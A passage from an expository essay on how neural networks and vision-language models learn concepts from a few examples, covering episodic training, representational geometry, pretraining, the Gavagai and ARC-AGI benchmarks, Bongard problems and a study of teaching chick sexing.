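For some years after 2016, much research went into training networks specifically for few-shot learning. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) argued that one-shot learning becomes much easier if the network has been trained to do it. Their procedure, episodic training, breaks a large labelled collection into thousands of small tasks called episodes. For each episode, the program picks a few classes and takes one or a few labelled pictures of each as the support set and other pictures of the same classes as queries. It then adjusts the network to label the queries correctly, and moves on to an episode with other classes.

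The labels must not keep the same meaning from one episode to the next. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes training a matching network with labels that are reshuffled after every update, so "class 1" may be tuna in one episode and robins in another. Memorising that tuna is class 1 therefore doesn't help the network, and it has to compare the query with the support set to get its answers.

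A matching network makes this comparison by a weighted vote. It gives each support example a weight proportional to the exponential of its similarity to the query, then adds up the weights for each class. If the similarity is the negative squared distance, the point (3, 2) in the example above gets 99.5% of the weight and class A gets a probability of 0.998. Vinyals and colleagues reported that their network did less well when all the classes were closely related, as in a test with dog breeds, and that each training step took more computation as the support set grew.

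Prototypical networks train on the same kind of episodes but compare the query with class averages. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) explains that all their adjustable weights lie in the embedding, and that training reduces the average of −ln p over the queries, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the query at (4, 3) belongs to A, its −ln p is only about 0.007. If it belongs to B, the value is about 5, and training shifts the embedding to bring such pictures closer to B.

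Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, doesn't fix a rule of comparison in advance. It looks for starting weights from which a little ordinary training on the support set gives a good classifier. In each episode, the program first takes a trial step from the current weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_support(θ)

L_support is the error on the support set, ∇ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The program then measures the error on the queries at θ′ and changes θ, the starting point, so that the same trial step would give a smaller error. At test time, it takes one or a few such steps using the labelled examples of the new concept.

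Researchers no longer consider episodic training essential. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues point to later studies in which ordinary supervised training equalled or beat it, especially when there were many training classes. The results in the table above fit with this, since none of those encoders was trained on episodes of the benchmark and a simple probe was enough.

### Labelled images in a prompt

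A vision-language model can take the whole support set as part of its input. The user enters each picture followed by its label, then the query with its label left blank. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change any of the model's weights.

To test whether a model learns from labelled pictures, researchers have to stop it from recognising the classes by name. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) used meaningless labels such as "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip". Each task had three classes from one of ten datasets, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Ministral 3, a small model with three billion parameters, scored 34.4% with one labelled picture per class, barely better than guessing. It scored 77.2% with two pictures per class, 82.4% with three and 85.4% with five.

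De Senneville and colleagues also looked at how the model compares the pictures. At the position just before each label, Ministral 3 represents its input with 3,072 numbers. Class averages of these raw numbers were almost useless for classifying the query. The researchers then trained a projection, a fixed way of combining the 3,072 numbers into a smaller set, on many thousands of tasks. After this projection, class averages classified the query correctly about 90% of the time, although most of the information lay in only about ten directions. The same directions worked for all ten datasets.

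A projection might pick out information that the model never uses, so they intervened on the model directly. Removing the fifteen most important directions in one middle layer cut accuracy with three pictures per class by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random directions cut it by 1.9. Doubling the strength of the fifteen directions raised accuracy by 3.9 points. So the model seems to rely on a comparison similar to the one in a prototypical network. But the comparison, as they isolated it, can't be the whole mechanism, because accuracy was still close to 70% after the removal.

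A vision-language model's answers can be less accurate than its internal information would allow. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, examined Qwen2-VL on tasks with ten classes and four pictures of each. The model has 784 attention heads, which are small components that gather information from different parts of the input. The group fitted a separate linear classifier to each head's output. About a quarter of the heads outperformed the model's final layer, and the best few did so by more than ten points. The group notes that many such models classify images less accurately than CLIP even though they contain a version of its image encoder, and that in-context accuracy tends to fall quickly when the prompt holds many classes and examples.

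A prompt can change what a model treats as similar, whereas a frozen image encoder gives a photograph the same embedding whatever the user asks. When the group joined photographs of birds and aircraft side by side, the most useful head focused on the bird when given the question "What type of bird is this?" and on the plane when given the corresponding question about planes. Adding a question about the subject, or a list of the candidate classes, also made the classes easier to separate inside the model.

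Models are worse at inferring from the pictures alone which similarity the user means. In *Show Me Examples*, Stracke, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave image-generating models a set of pictures with something in common, plus a query picture, and asked for new pictures that kept only the relevant aspect of the query. For example, if the set shows vehicles and the query shows a vehicle and a dog, the new pictures should leave out the dog. The models often ignored the set and reproduced whatever was most prominent in the query. A model that Stracke and colleagues trained for this task did much better, so the ability can be taught. However, the test requires models to generate pictures, and a model that fails it might still choose correctly between existing ones.

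### Why some concepts are easier than others

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out how often the class-average method should fail for a given pair of concepts. They picture the embeddings of all photographs of one concept as a cloud in a space of many dimensions, and approximate the cloud by an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. The learner gets m examples from each of two clouds, a and b, and averages them. A new case from a then has the error rate H(SNR_a), where H(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

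SNR_a ≈ ½ · [‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D_a m) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖²]

A ratio of 0 means an error rate of 50%, a ratio of 1 means 16%, and a ratio of 2 means 2.3%. The top of the fraction measures how much farther a case from class a is, on average, from the wrong class's average than from its own. The bottom measures how much that difference varies from case to case.

The first term, ‖Δx₀‖², is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds divided by R_a², the squared radius of cloud a. Two concepts are therefore easy to distinguish when their centres are far apart compared with the spread within a concept.

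The term with R_b²/R_a² compares the sizes of the clouds. The average of m examples tends to be further from the true centre when the cloud is larger, and closer when m is larger. If a is much more varied than b, the average of a few a examples can be so far off that cases from a lie closer to the average of b. The classifier then makes more errors on one class than on the other. With one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, it got 87% of the prairie gentians right but only 44% of the plumbagos, worse than guessing. The effect fades as m grows.

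D_a is the effective number of dimensions in which cloud a varies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are its radii in the different directions, then D_a = (ΣRᵢ²)²/ΣRᵢ⁴. Ten equal radii give a value of 10, and a single radius much larger than the rest gives a value close to 1. For a given total spread, a concept that varies in more dimensions is easier to learn. A distance in many dimensions is a sum of many small differences, some larger and some smaller than usual, and these deviations tend to cancel out. In one or two dimensions, a single unlucky example can distort the distance.

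The last two terms measure overlap between signal and noise. U_a and U_b describe the directions in which the clouds spread out, and the terms are large when cases vary along the line that joins the two centres. Suppose gourmet and ordinary tuna differ mainly in how neatly the food is arranged. If gourmet dishes range from very neat to rather messy, some will be classified as ordinary. The U_b term shrinks with more examples because it comes from errors in the average of b, but the U_a term doesn't, because it comes from variation among the new cases.

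In an invented case, the two clouds are the same size, ‖Δx₀‖² = 0.4, D_a = 25 and both overlap terms equal 0.01. With one example per concept, the ratio is 0.2/√0.06, or 0.82, and the error rate is 21%. With five examples, the ratio is 1.41 and the error rate is 8%. Even with unlimited examples, the ratio rises only to 2, which leaves an error rate of 2.3%. If D_a were 50 with everything else unchanged, the error rate with one example would be 16% instead of 21%.

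Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on ResNet50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 ImageNet categories. They chose 1,000 other categories, such as coati and numbat, and measured the shape of each cloud from 500 photographs. For almost a million ordered pairs of categories, they compared the predicted error with the actual error of a classifier trained on a few examples. The two matched very closely, although the real clouds can't be exact ellipsoids. Average accuracy on these pairs was 92.0% with one example of each category and 98.6% with five. These figures are for choosing between two categories, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above, where a query may have a thousand possible labels.

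The formula explains why a concept is easy or hard to learn, but it is not much use for predicting the difficulty of a new one. Five photographs are too few to measure the shape of the concept's cloud, and someone who has enough to measure it, such as 500, no longer needs to learn from only a few examples.

The theory also implies that, in clouds with many dimensions, the number of examples the nearest-neighbour rule needs to outperform averaging grows exponentially with the dimension. For ResNet50 it needed roughly e^(D/10) examples per concept, where D is the number of dimensions that Sorscher and colleagues kept. This is about 7 examples for 20 dimensions and 55 for 40. A more refined linear classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, was no better than averaging with up to about eight examples, but was better with more.

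Sorscher and colleagues applied the same analysis to recordings from macaque monkeys' brains. Other researchers had recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, while the monkeys looked at 64 computer-generated objects in various positions and against various backgrounds. Sorscher and colleagues treated the activity at these sites as an embedding. With five examples per object, a classifier using class averages told pairs of objects apart 84% of the time, and the formula again predicted the errors for individual pairs well. Accuracy was 69% with activity from V4, an earlier stage. On the same pictures, ResNet50 reached 93% and AlexNet, an older network, reached 80%.

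In this experiment, a computer, not the monkeys, learned the new concepts, using recordings of the monkeys' brain activity. The result shows that this activity contains the information in a convenient form, but not that monkeys use it in this way. The similarity between brains and networks is also limited. In the networks, the number of dimensions grew in the early layers and fell in the later ones, while in the monkeys it fell up to V4 and then rose.

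### Where the knowledge comes from

The geometry suits few-shot learning only after training. When Sorscher and colleagues used ResNet50 with random weights, the same averaging rule with the same five examples was right 56% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the trained network. Averaging raw pixels did better than the untrained network, at 66%. Networks pretrained on more categories did better on new ones.

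Pretraining helps more when the material is similar to the new classes, and standard benchmarks usually allow this. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues at the University of Alicante measured the difference on eight datasets, covering handwritten characters in several scripts, Egyptian symbols, musical notation, medical scans and everyday photographs. On each, they tested matching networks, prototypical networks and relation networks, which learn their own measure of similarity. The networks were either not pretrained, pretrained on other classes from the same dataset, or pretrained on one of the other datasets. The tasks had five or twenty classes, with one, five or ten examples of each.

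Pretraining on the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points on average compared with no pretraining, while pretraining on a different dataset raised it by 23.75 points. Most of the benefit therefore remained when the dataset changed, but a benchmark that pretrains and tests on the same kind of picture overstates the accuracy one could expect on an unfamiliar kind by nearly ten points. The gap between same-dataset and different-dataset pretraining was only 2 to 3 points for everyday photographs, but much larger for scripts, symbols and music.

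The average of 23.75 points covers large differences between sources. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, classifiers pretrained on other Omniglot characters scored 61.7% on tasks with twenty classes and five examples of each. Pretraining on the other datasets gave scores from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best of them worked better than Omniglot itself. For twenty-class tasks with everyday photographs, pretraining on unrelated datasets lowered performance on average. Combining several measures of similarity between datasets into one score usually identified a good source in advance, and half the time the chosen source came within 1.37 points of the best one available.

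The labelled examples can partly make up for poorly matched pretraining data. Further training on the support set raised the accuracy of a network pretrained on another dataset by 3.8 points with one example per class and by 10.15 points with ten. It helped much less when the network had been pretrained on the same dataset, and with one example per class it slightly lowered accuracy.

Pretraining can help nearly as much without labels. In one version of the experiment, the program treated every unlabelled image as a separate class, with slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies as the examples. This pretraining, followed by the extra training on the support set, gave an average gain of 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 points for labelled pretraining on the same sources. Most of what the network needs to learn therefore seems to be which kinds of changes to a picture don't matter, rather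 than the names of particular things.

The Alicante team rescaled every image to 40 by 40 pixels so that the same network could handle all the datasets, and pretrained on only one modest dataset at a time. An encoder such as CLIP was trained on an enormous range of pictures from the web, so it is hard to say what would count as a different subject for it. Its training data probably also included many examples of the test classes. PE-Core-L classifies 83.8% of the benchmark correctly from the class names alone, and sixteen labelled images per class add only 7.6 points.

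Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tested what happens when CLIP doesn't know the classes. Retraining it without them would be far too expensive, and OpenAI has not released the training data, so they made CLIP unlearn the classes of one dataset at a time, using seven datasets that included dogs, birds, cars, flowers and aircraft. Their procedure estimates how much each weight in the network matters for the classes to be forgotten and for other classes that CLIP should keep, then shrinks the weights that matter mainly for the classes to be forgotten. On five other datasets, accuracy fell by at most about three points.

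They then gave thirteen few-shot methods between one and sixteen labelled images per class. Accuracy averaged about 55 percentage points lower than with the original CLIP. The accuracy of CoOp, which keeps CLIP frozen and adjusts a numerical version of its text prompt, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. The methods seemed to have learned very little from the examples and to have mostly drawn on what CLIP had already learned.

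But a fourteenth method, which Kravets and colleagues designed themselves, fell only from 75.4% to 56%. With sixteen images per class, it reached 76.9% on the altered CLIP, where CoOp reached 22.0%. Both methods started from the same altered network, so its image embedding must still have contained much of the information needed to tell the classes apart. The alteration had mainly removed the link between the pictures and their names. The new method can move a name's embedding freely to where the pictures are, while most of the others stay close to what CLIP already has. The 55 points therefore partly measure how strongly these methods depend on names. The study did not include a plain average of image embeddings, which doesn't use names at all.

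Unlearning might also damage a network in ways that never training on the classes would not. To check this, Kravets and colleagues trained small versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all the dogs, all the birds or all the vehicles, and compared them with versions that were trained on everything and then made to unlearn the same group. Most methods did about equally badly on both. The team's own method, however, scored 34.7% on birds after unlearning and 17.5% when the network had been trained without them. Unlearning evidently left some knowledge behind, so the 56% is probably too high for classes that are truly new.

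In these experiments, most of the knowledge came from pretraining, but how specific it had to be varied. ResNet50 could tell a coati from a numbat, although its pretraining data included neither, because the distinctions it had learned for a thousand other categories carried over. The small CLIP model pretrained without bird images had a harder task, because it had to separate many kinds of bird without having been trained on any. A few examples can select and combine distinctions that the embedding already makes, but if two kinds of case have nearly the same embedding, no choice of boundary will separate them. This often happens with concepts that depend on a relation between objects rather than on overall appearance.

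## Which concepts are still hard to learn from a few examples?

A few-shot learner can fail because its embedding misses the relevant distinction. It can also fail with a good embedding if the concept isn't based on similarity, as when one word covers both frogs and trucks. A learner that reasons about rules can also fail by looking for a rule about colour when the concept concerns shape. These failures need different remedies, but an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them. For example, a better encoder wouldn't help a learner that is looking for the wrong kind of rule.

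### A woolly horse with tiger stripes

The Gavagai Benchmark of Ogata and colleagues helps to separate these causes. Half of it consists of artificial pictures of animals with swapped coats, such as a horse with sheep's wool and tiger stripes. They combine eight shapes, five textures and five patterns. An image generator made 1,600 pictures, and human annotators accepted 1,103 of them.

In each task, the model sees one animal labelled "yes", one to five labelled "no", and a query. Suppose the rule concerns a single attribute and the yes picture is a striped woolly horse. The rule must be the shape if the no picture is a striped woolly pig, but the stripes if it is a plain woolly horse. The yes picture and the eight queries are the same in both tasks, so a model has to use the no pictures to do well.

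Two of the eight queries belong to the concept, and they share nothing with the yes picture except the defining attribute. When the rule is "horse", one of them might be a scaly horse with cow patches. Because most queries are negative, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive queries and the accuracy on negative ones. Guessing and always answering no both score 0.5.

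Image encoders did poorly. Ogata and colleagues tested CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP with a rule that accepts a query if its embedding is more similar to the yes picture than to the no pictures on average. All three scored about 0.61. They scored 0.70 to 0.75 when the concept was a shape, but only about 0.54 when it was a pattern.

The comparison rule causes some of the errors, and would do so even with an ideal embedding that stored shape, texture and pattern separately and with equal weight. If the yes and no pictures differ only in pattern, their shapes and textures cancel out of the comparison, and a striped query is correctly accepted. But a query with leopard spots matches neither picture, so it is accepted or rejected almost at random. With all the positive queries right and half the negative ones, balanced accuracy would be 0.75. The real encoders scored about 0.64 on tasks where the no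 pictures differed in just one attribute, so their embeddings also cause some of the errors.

### Concepts made of unlike parts

Similarity is also a poor guide to disjunctive ("either this or that") concepts. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught simple classifiers Lewis Carroll's invented words, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". A frozen DINOv2 network embedded the pictures, which were small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each task had three words with five labelled pictures per word, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Each word covered one or two categories. The table shows how often three kinds of learner chose the right word for a new picture.

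| What the word covers | Class averages | Stored examples | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| one category | 94.3% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| two similar categories | 84.7% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| two moderately different categories | 65.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| two very different categories | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.5% |

An average fails here because it can lie far from all the examples it summarises. Suppose "slithy" covers frogs, which lie at (0, 0) in the embedding, and trucks, which lie at (8, 0). Their average is (4, 0), where there are no pictures of either. Cats, which have their own word, lie at (1, 3). A new frog's squared distance is 16 from the slithy average and 10 from the cats, so the classifier calls it a cat. A truck's squared distance is 16 from the slithy average and 58 from the cats, so the classifier gets it right. If the second category were toads at (2, 0) instead of trucks, the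 average would be (1, 0), at a squared distance of only 1 from the frog, and the classifier would label the frog correctly.

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues suggests the same. Joining two distant categories into one concept spreads its examples widely, so the distance to other concepts shrinks relative to that spread. Most of the spread lies along the line between the two categories, which brings the effective number of dimensions down towards one. Averaging more examples would not help either, because it would only locate the empty midpoint between the categories more precisely.

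Storing the individual examples should avoid this problem, but in Vera's experiment the learner that stored them did no better than the averages, so averaging can't be the whole cause. Another likely cause is that five pictures have to cover two categories, which leaves at most two pictures for one of them. When the categories are similar, a picture of one also helps with the other, but a picture of a truck doesn't help the learner recognise frogs. If this is right, a learner that stores examples should overcome the problem when given more of them, while one that averages them should not. The scores above can't test this, because every word had five pictures.

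Vera also tested whether the difficult pairs were hard because they made no sense as concepts. Vera took 100 pairs of categories from a larger collection and measured the visual distance between them in the embedding and their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Pairs that looked alike but differed in meaning scored 87.7%, almost the same as pairs that were close in both respects. Pairs that were related in meaning but looked different scored 82.4%. After accounting for visual distance, distance in meaning explained almost none of the remaining variation in accuracy.

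These differences are small because most of the pairs were only moderately near or far, but they suggest that a learner on a frozen encoder doesn't use the reason a person might give for grouping two things. A teacher can get round this by teaching "frog" and "truck" as separate words and then joining them with "or", but only if she knows the parts of her concept and has enough examples of each.

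### Looking for the wrong kind of rule

A vision-language model can describe the animals in words and eliminate candidate rules, so it doesn't have to rely on similarity. In the Gavagai tasks, the best models did far better than the encoders, but only with a hint. Given just the labelled pictures, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.71 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.75. The scores rose to 0.89 and 0.90 when Ogata and colleagues told the models that the hidden rule depended on exactly one of three attributes: shape, texture or pattern. The hint didn't say which attribute mattered or list the possible shapes, textures and patterns.

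Ogata and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble working out what kinds of rule to consider. That is probably right, but the gain from the hint overstates the trouble, because some of it comes from making an ambiguous question clear. Without the hint, a model can take the concept to be "striped woolly horse", which fits all its examples, yet it will then answer no to every query and score 0.5. The hint rules out this reading by saying that only one attribute counts.

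The team tested the two parts of the hint separately on six open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.59 when told only that some hidden rule explained the labels. It scored 0.63 when also told the three kinds of attribute but allowed combinations, 0.62 when told instead that a single property mattered, and 0.66 with both. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, naming the kinds of attribute helped slightly, while the single-property hint alone lowered the score. The three smaller models scored between 0.50 and 0.59 whatever they were told. The team did not run this comparison on GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unknown how their gains of 0.17 and 0.16 divide between the two parts.

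A one-sentence hint from a teacher about which attributes matter ("look at the coat, not the animal") may help more than several extra pictures. But the teacher has to know which attributes matter, and the model has to be strong enough to use the hint.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

A model that misclassifies a striped horse may have misread the stripes, or it may have read everything correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. To separate these possibilities, Ogata and colleagues replaced the pictures with text, such as "shape: horse, texture: sheep wool, pattern: plain", and tested sixteen open models with 1 billion to 38 billion parameters.

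Given the rule and a correct description of the query, fifteen of the sixteen models scored 0.97 or more, so they could nearly always apply a rule. When the researchers withheld the rule and gave correct descriptions of all the pictures, ten of the models scored between 0.46 and 0.69, even though they no longer had to interpret the pictures themselves. These models mainly had trouble inferring the rule.

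The stronger models varied more. In another version, each model first identified the attributes in every picture itself, then either reasoned from its own descriptions or passed them to a small program that eliminated candidate rules without error. The table gives balanced accuracy for the largest model in each family, always with the hint about shape, texture and pattern.

| Model | Pictures | Own descriptions | Correct descriptions | Own descriptions, program reasons |
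|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Qwen gained more from error-free reasoning than from correct descriptions, so reasoning was its larger weakness. InternVL's larger weakness was seeing. It reasoned almost perfectly from correct descriptions but identified the texture in only 63% of pictures, compared with 91% for Qwen. A single decision involves three to seven pictures, so even occasional misreadings can make many answers wrong. Of the sixteen models, nine gained more from better reasoning and seven from better seeing.

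The comparison has a weakness, because replacing pictures with text also changes the task. Two of the models did worse with correct descriptions than with the pictures. A model may also classify a picture using something other than the attributes it gives when asked to describe it.

Much of the difficulty in reasoning came from combining evidence from different pictures. In some tasks, a single picture labelled "no" rules out both rival attributes, as the striped woolly pig does. In others, one "no" picture rules out the wool and another rules out the stripes. Given correct descriptions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.95 when each "no" picture was sufficient by itself and 0.72 when it had to combine two. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, working from the pictures, scored at most 0.02 lower on the tasks that required combining two.

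Dividing the work into steps helped the open models. Ogata and colleagues had a model list candidate rules in one request, check each rule against each labelled picture in separate requests, and then judge the query. Without any hint about the attributes, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 0.55 to 0.69, higher than its score with the hint. Asking the same model to do every step in a single answer raised its score only to 0.60.

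### Species that nobody had described before

The other half of the benchmark uses photographs of 297 species (285 animals and 12 fungi) that biologists have formally described since 2025, so their names are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The model receives one photograph of a new species and three of other species, then classifies further photographs. The team removed the backgrounds and left out species that can't be told apart by their outward appearance.

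A new species was harder to learn when the other species were closely related to it. When they shared only its phylum, as a fish and a turtle do with a frog, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.98 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.93. When they belonged to the same genus, as with several kinds of jumping spider, both models scored about 0.76. On these same-genus species, BioCLIP 2, an encoder trained on pictures of organisms, scored 0.68, and the general-purpose CLIP scored 0.65.

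The requests that divided the reasoning into steps gave no benefit within a genus. Qwen3-VL 32B went from 0.722 to 0.723, and InternVL3.5 38B fell from 0.73 to 0.65. One would expect this if the models weren't picking up the relevant differences in shape and marking. For example, a model that can't detect the spacing of two pale bands can't use a rule about that spacing, and may never propose one.

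Poor vision is probably not the only reason for the 0.76, though. One photograph doesn't show which features vary within the species, so even a careful observer could mistake an individual's odd marking for a mark of the species, and three relatives may not rule that out. Accuracy generally rose when the open models received more "no" pictures, especially of closely related species, so some of the errors came from too little evidence. Ogata and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is hard to say how much of the gap a good naturalist could close.

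### Rules about relations

A rule can also depend on how the things in a picture are arranged. For example, the concept might be "the triangle is on the concave side of the arc". Moving the triangle across the arc changes the label, even though the picture looks almost the same. Redrawing both shapes at another size changes the picture more but keeps the label. Similarity can therefore mislead a classifier, because the most similar example may well have the wrong label.

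The Bongard problems are a hundred puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each shows six drawings that fit a concept and six that don't, and the solver has to state the rule. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which the average person solved about 47 of 99 problems and OpenAI's o1 model solved 43. In their own tests, GPT-4o solved 24 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44.

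Making Claude test its ideas raised its total to 51. The model proposes several rules and writes short programs to check them against the drawings. A rule such as "elongated, not compact" needs a numerical threshold, which the system finds by trying different values. If no program classifies at least 90% of the labelled drawings correctly, the model classifies the drawings by looking at them instead. Programs worked better for spatial rules, while looking directly worked better for rules that depended on general concepts.

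The system failed to learn the concept that combined a triangle and an arc. The models had handled triangles and concave shapes about as well as people did in earlier problems, but Claude never proposed the combination, so checking its hypotheses could not have found the right one. Claude also had trouble seeing the drawings accurately, and classified only 83.5% of the held-out drawings correctly even when Langenfeld and colleagues supplied the correct rule.

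Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *RuleForge* (2026) still describes multimodal models as struggling with abstract rules, but it bases this on earlier analyses. Results on another set of puzzles have changed much faster.

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. In the original format, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. One can treat the rule as a concept whose cases are pairs of grids, although the task isn't quite sorting. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize (2024), which organises the annual competition, reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024.

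The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was harder for machines. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the competition winner scored 24% and the best commercial model 37.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25% and four teams had passed 85%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% in ARC Prize's table of results, and several models had reached 98.5% on the first version.

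ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with small games that have no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. At its launch in March 2026, people could complete all the games while the best AI scored 0.26%, according to the announcement reposted in Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. ARC Prize's table also lists 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

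The 100% came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The preceding model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

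Memory matters so much because the player has to remember which rules it has already eliminated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved, so the low scores of early 2026 were partly due to forgetting. Still, 70.3% is a fair measure of how well GPT-6.2 Astra does when it must decide for itself what to write down.

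The successful systems write out possible rules as text or code rather than comparing embeddings. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing out the workings of a game as logical rules in its own shorthand, and the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that does something similar with a compressed open model and no internet connection. For grid puzzles, its agents write programs that transform the input and test them. For games, they try short sequences of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards.

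The strongest systems can now learn relational rules, though a correct answer doesn't prove that a system found the rule the task's designers intended. Many cheaper models still fail at the games in ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, reached 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.75 on the artificial animals without a hint and 0.76 on species of the same genus, but 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's table. Several differences between the tests could explain this. An ARC-AGI-3 grid consists of cells with exact colours, so there is little to misread, and a player who is unsure about a rule can try something and see what happens. The Gavagai tasks provide a small, fixed set of pictures and require a one-word answer. The new species are even harder for a system that writes rules down because, as Ogata and colleagues point out, the features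 that distinguish them from their relatives often have no established name.

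## Can examples convey what experts cannot put into words?

A naturalist may tell two jumping spiders apart by a mark that has no name, and a sushi chef may recognize good fish without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described such tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. His best-known example is that people can pick out a face among a thousand others but can't say how they do it.

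Polanyi's claim covers two situations. The expert may not have stated her rule yet, although she or someone who studied her could. Or the rule may be impossible to state, in the sense that no description a person could follow would reproduce her verdicts. (A trained classifier is also a written rule of a sort, but it is a long list of numbers that a person could not follow.) In the first case, a good interview might replace thousands of labels, while in the second, labels are the only way to pass the skill on.

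A good way to test whether an expert's skill can be put into words is to write down a candidate rule and see what novices can do with it. This is better than asking the experts, because someone who has never managed to state her rule can't know whether another person could. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, ran this test on chick sexing, a skill reputed to be inexplicable.

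### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the visible signs of sex, such as the rooster's comb, appear only after a month. Professional sexers therefore open a day-old chick's vent with their fingers and look at a pinhead-sized bead of tissue. The five professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed reported a best accuracy of 99.4% on average, at about 960 chicks an hour. They took about two and a half months to reach 95% and between two and six years to reach their best. They learned on live birds while experts checked their answers, so they were in effect learning from about a million labelled examples a year.

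Biederman had looked at published photographs of the bead on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years, to circle the important region in each of eighteen photographs. When they compared the circled regions, they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of the contrast. Some of the other sexers had already put part of this knowledge into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy".

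The researchers put the rule on a single sheet, explaining where to find the bead and comparing the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and the female shape to an upside-down pine tree or something flattish. Thirty-six students and faculty members sorted the eighteen photographs, nine of each sex, without being told which answers were right. About half then read the sheet for roughly a minute and sorted the photographs again in a new order. The table also includes scores that give more weight to the more common types of bead.

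| Group | Every photograph counts equally | Weighted by how common the type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who sorted the photographs twice without reading the sheet scored 59.0% and then 54.1%, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Before the instruction, the share of novices who got each photograph right correlated at 0.21 with the share of professionals who did. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two random halves of the professionals. This suggests that both groups were judging the shape of the bead and went wrong where the photograph misrepresented it. For instance, all five professionals misjudged a female whose hollow bead looked rounded from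 the camera's angle.

The result refutes the idea that nobody could put the main distinction into words. It took one minute to convey what the sexers had learned from thousands of birds. But the researchers worked out the rule from the same eighteen photographs they used in the test, so the 84% shows that novices can apply the rule and is not an estimate of their accuracy on new chicks. The comparison with the professionals also favours the novices. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and professionals at work can press on an unclear bead and watch its shape change, which they cannot do with a photograph. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their trainees could do the job, which also takes a good deal of manual skill.

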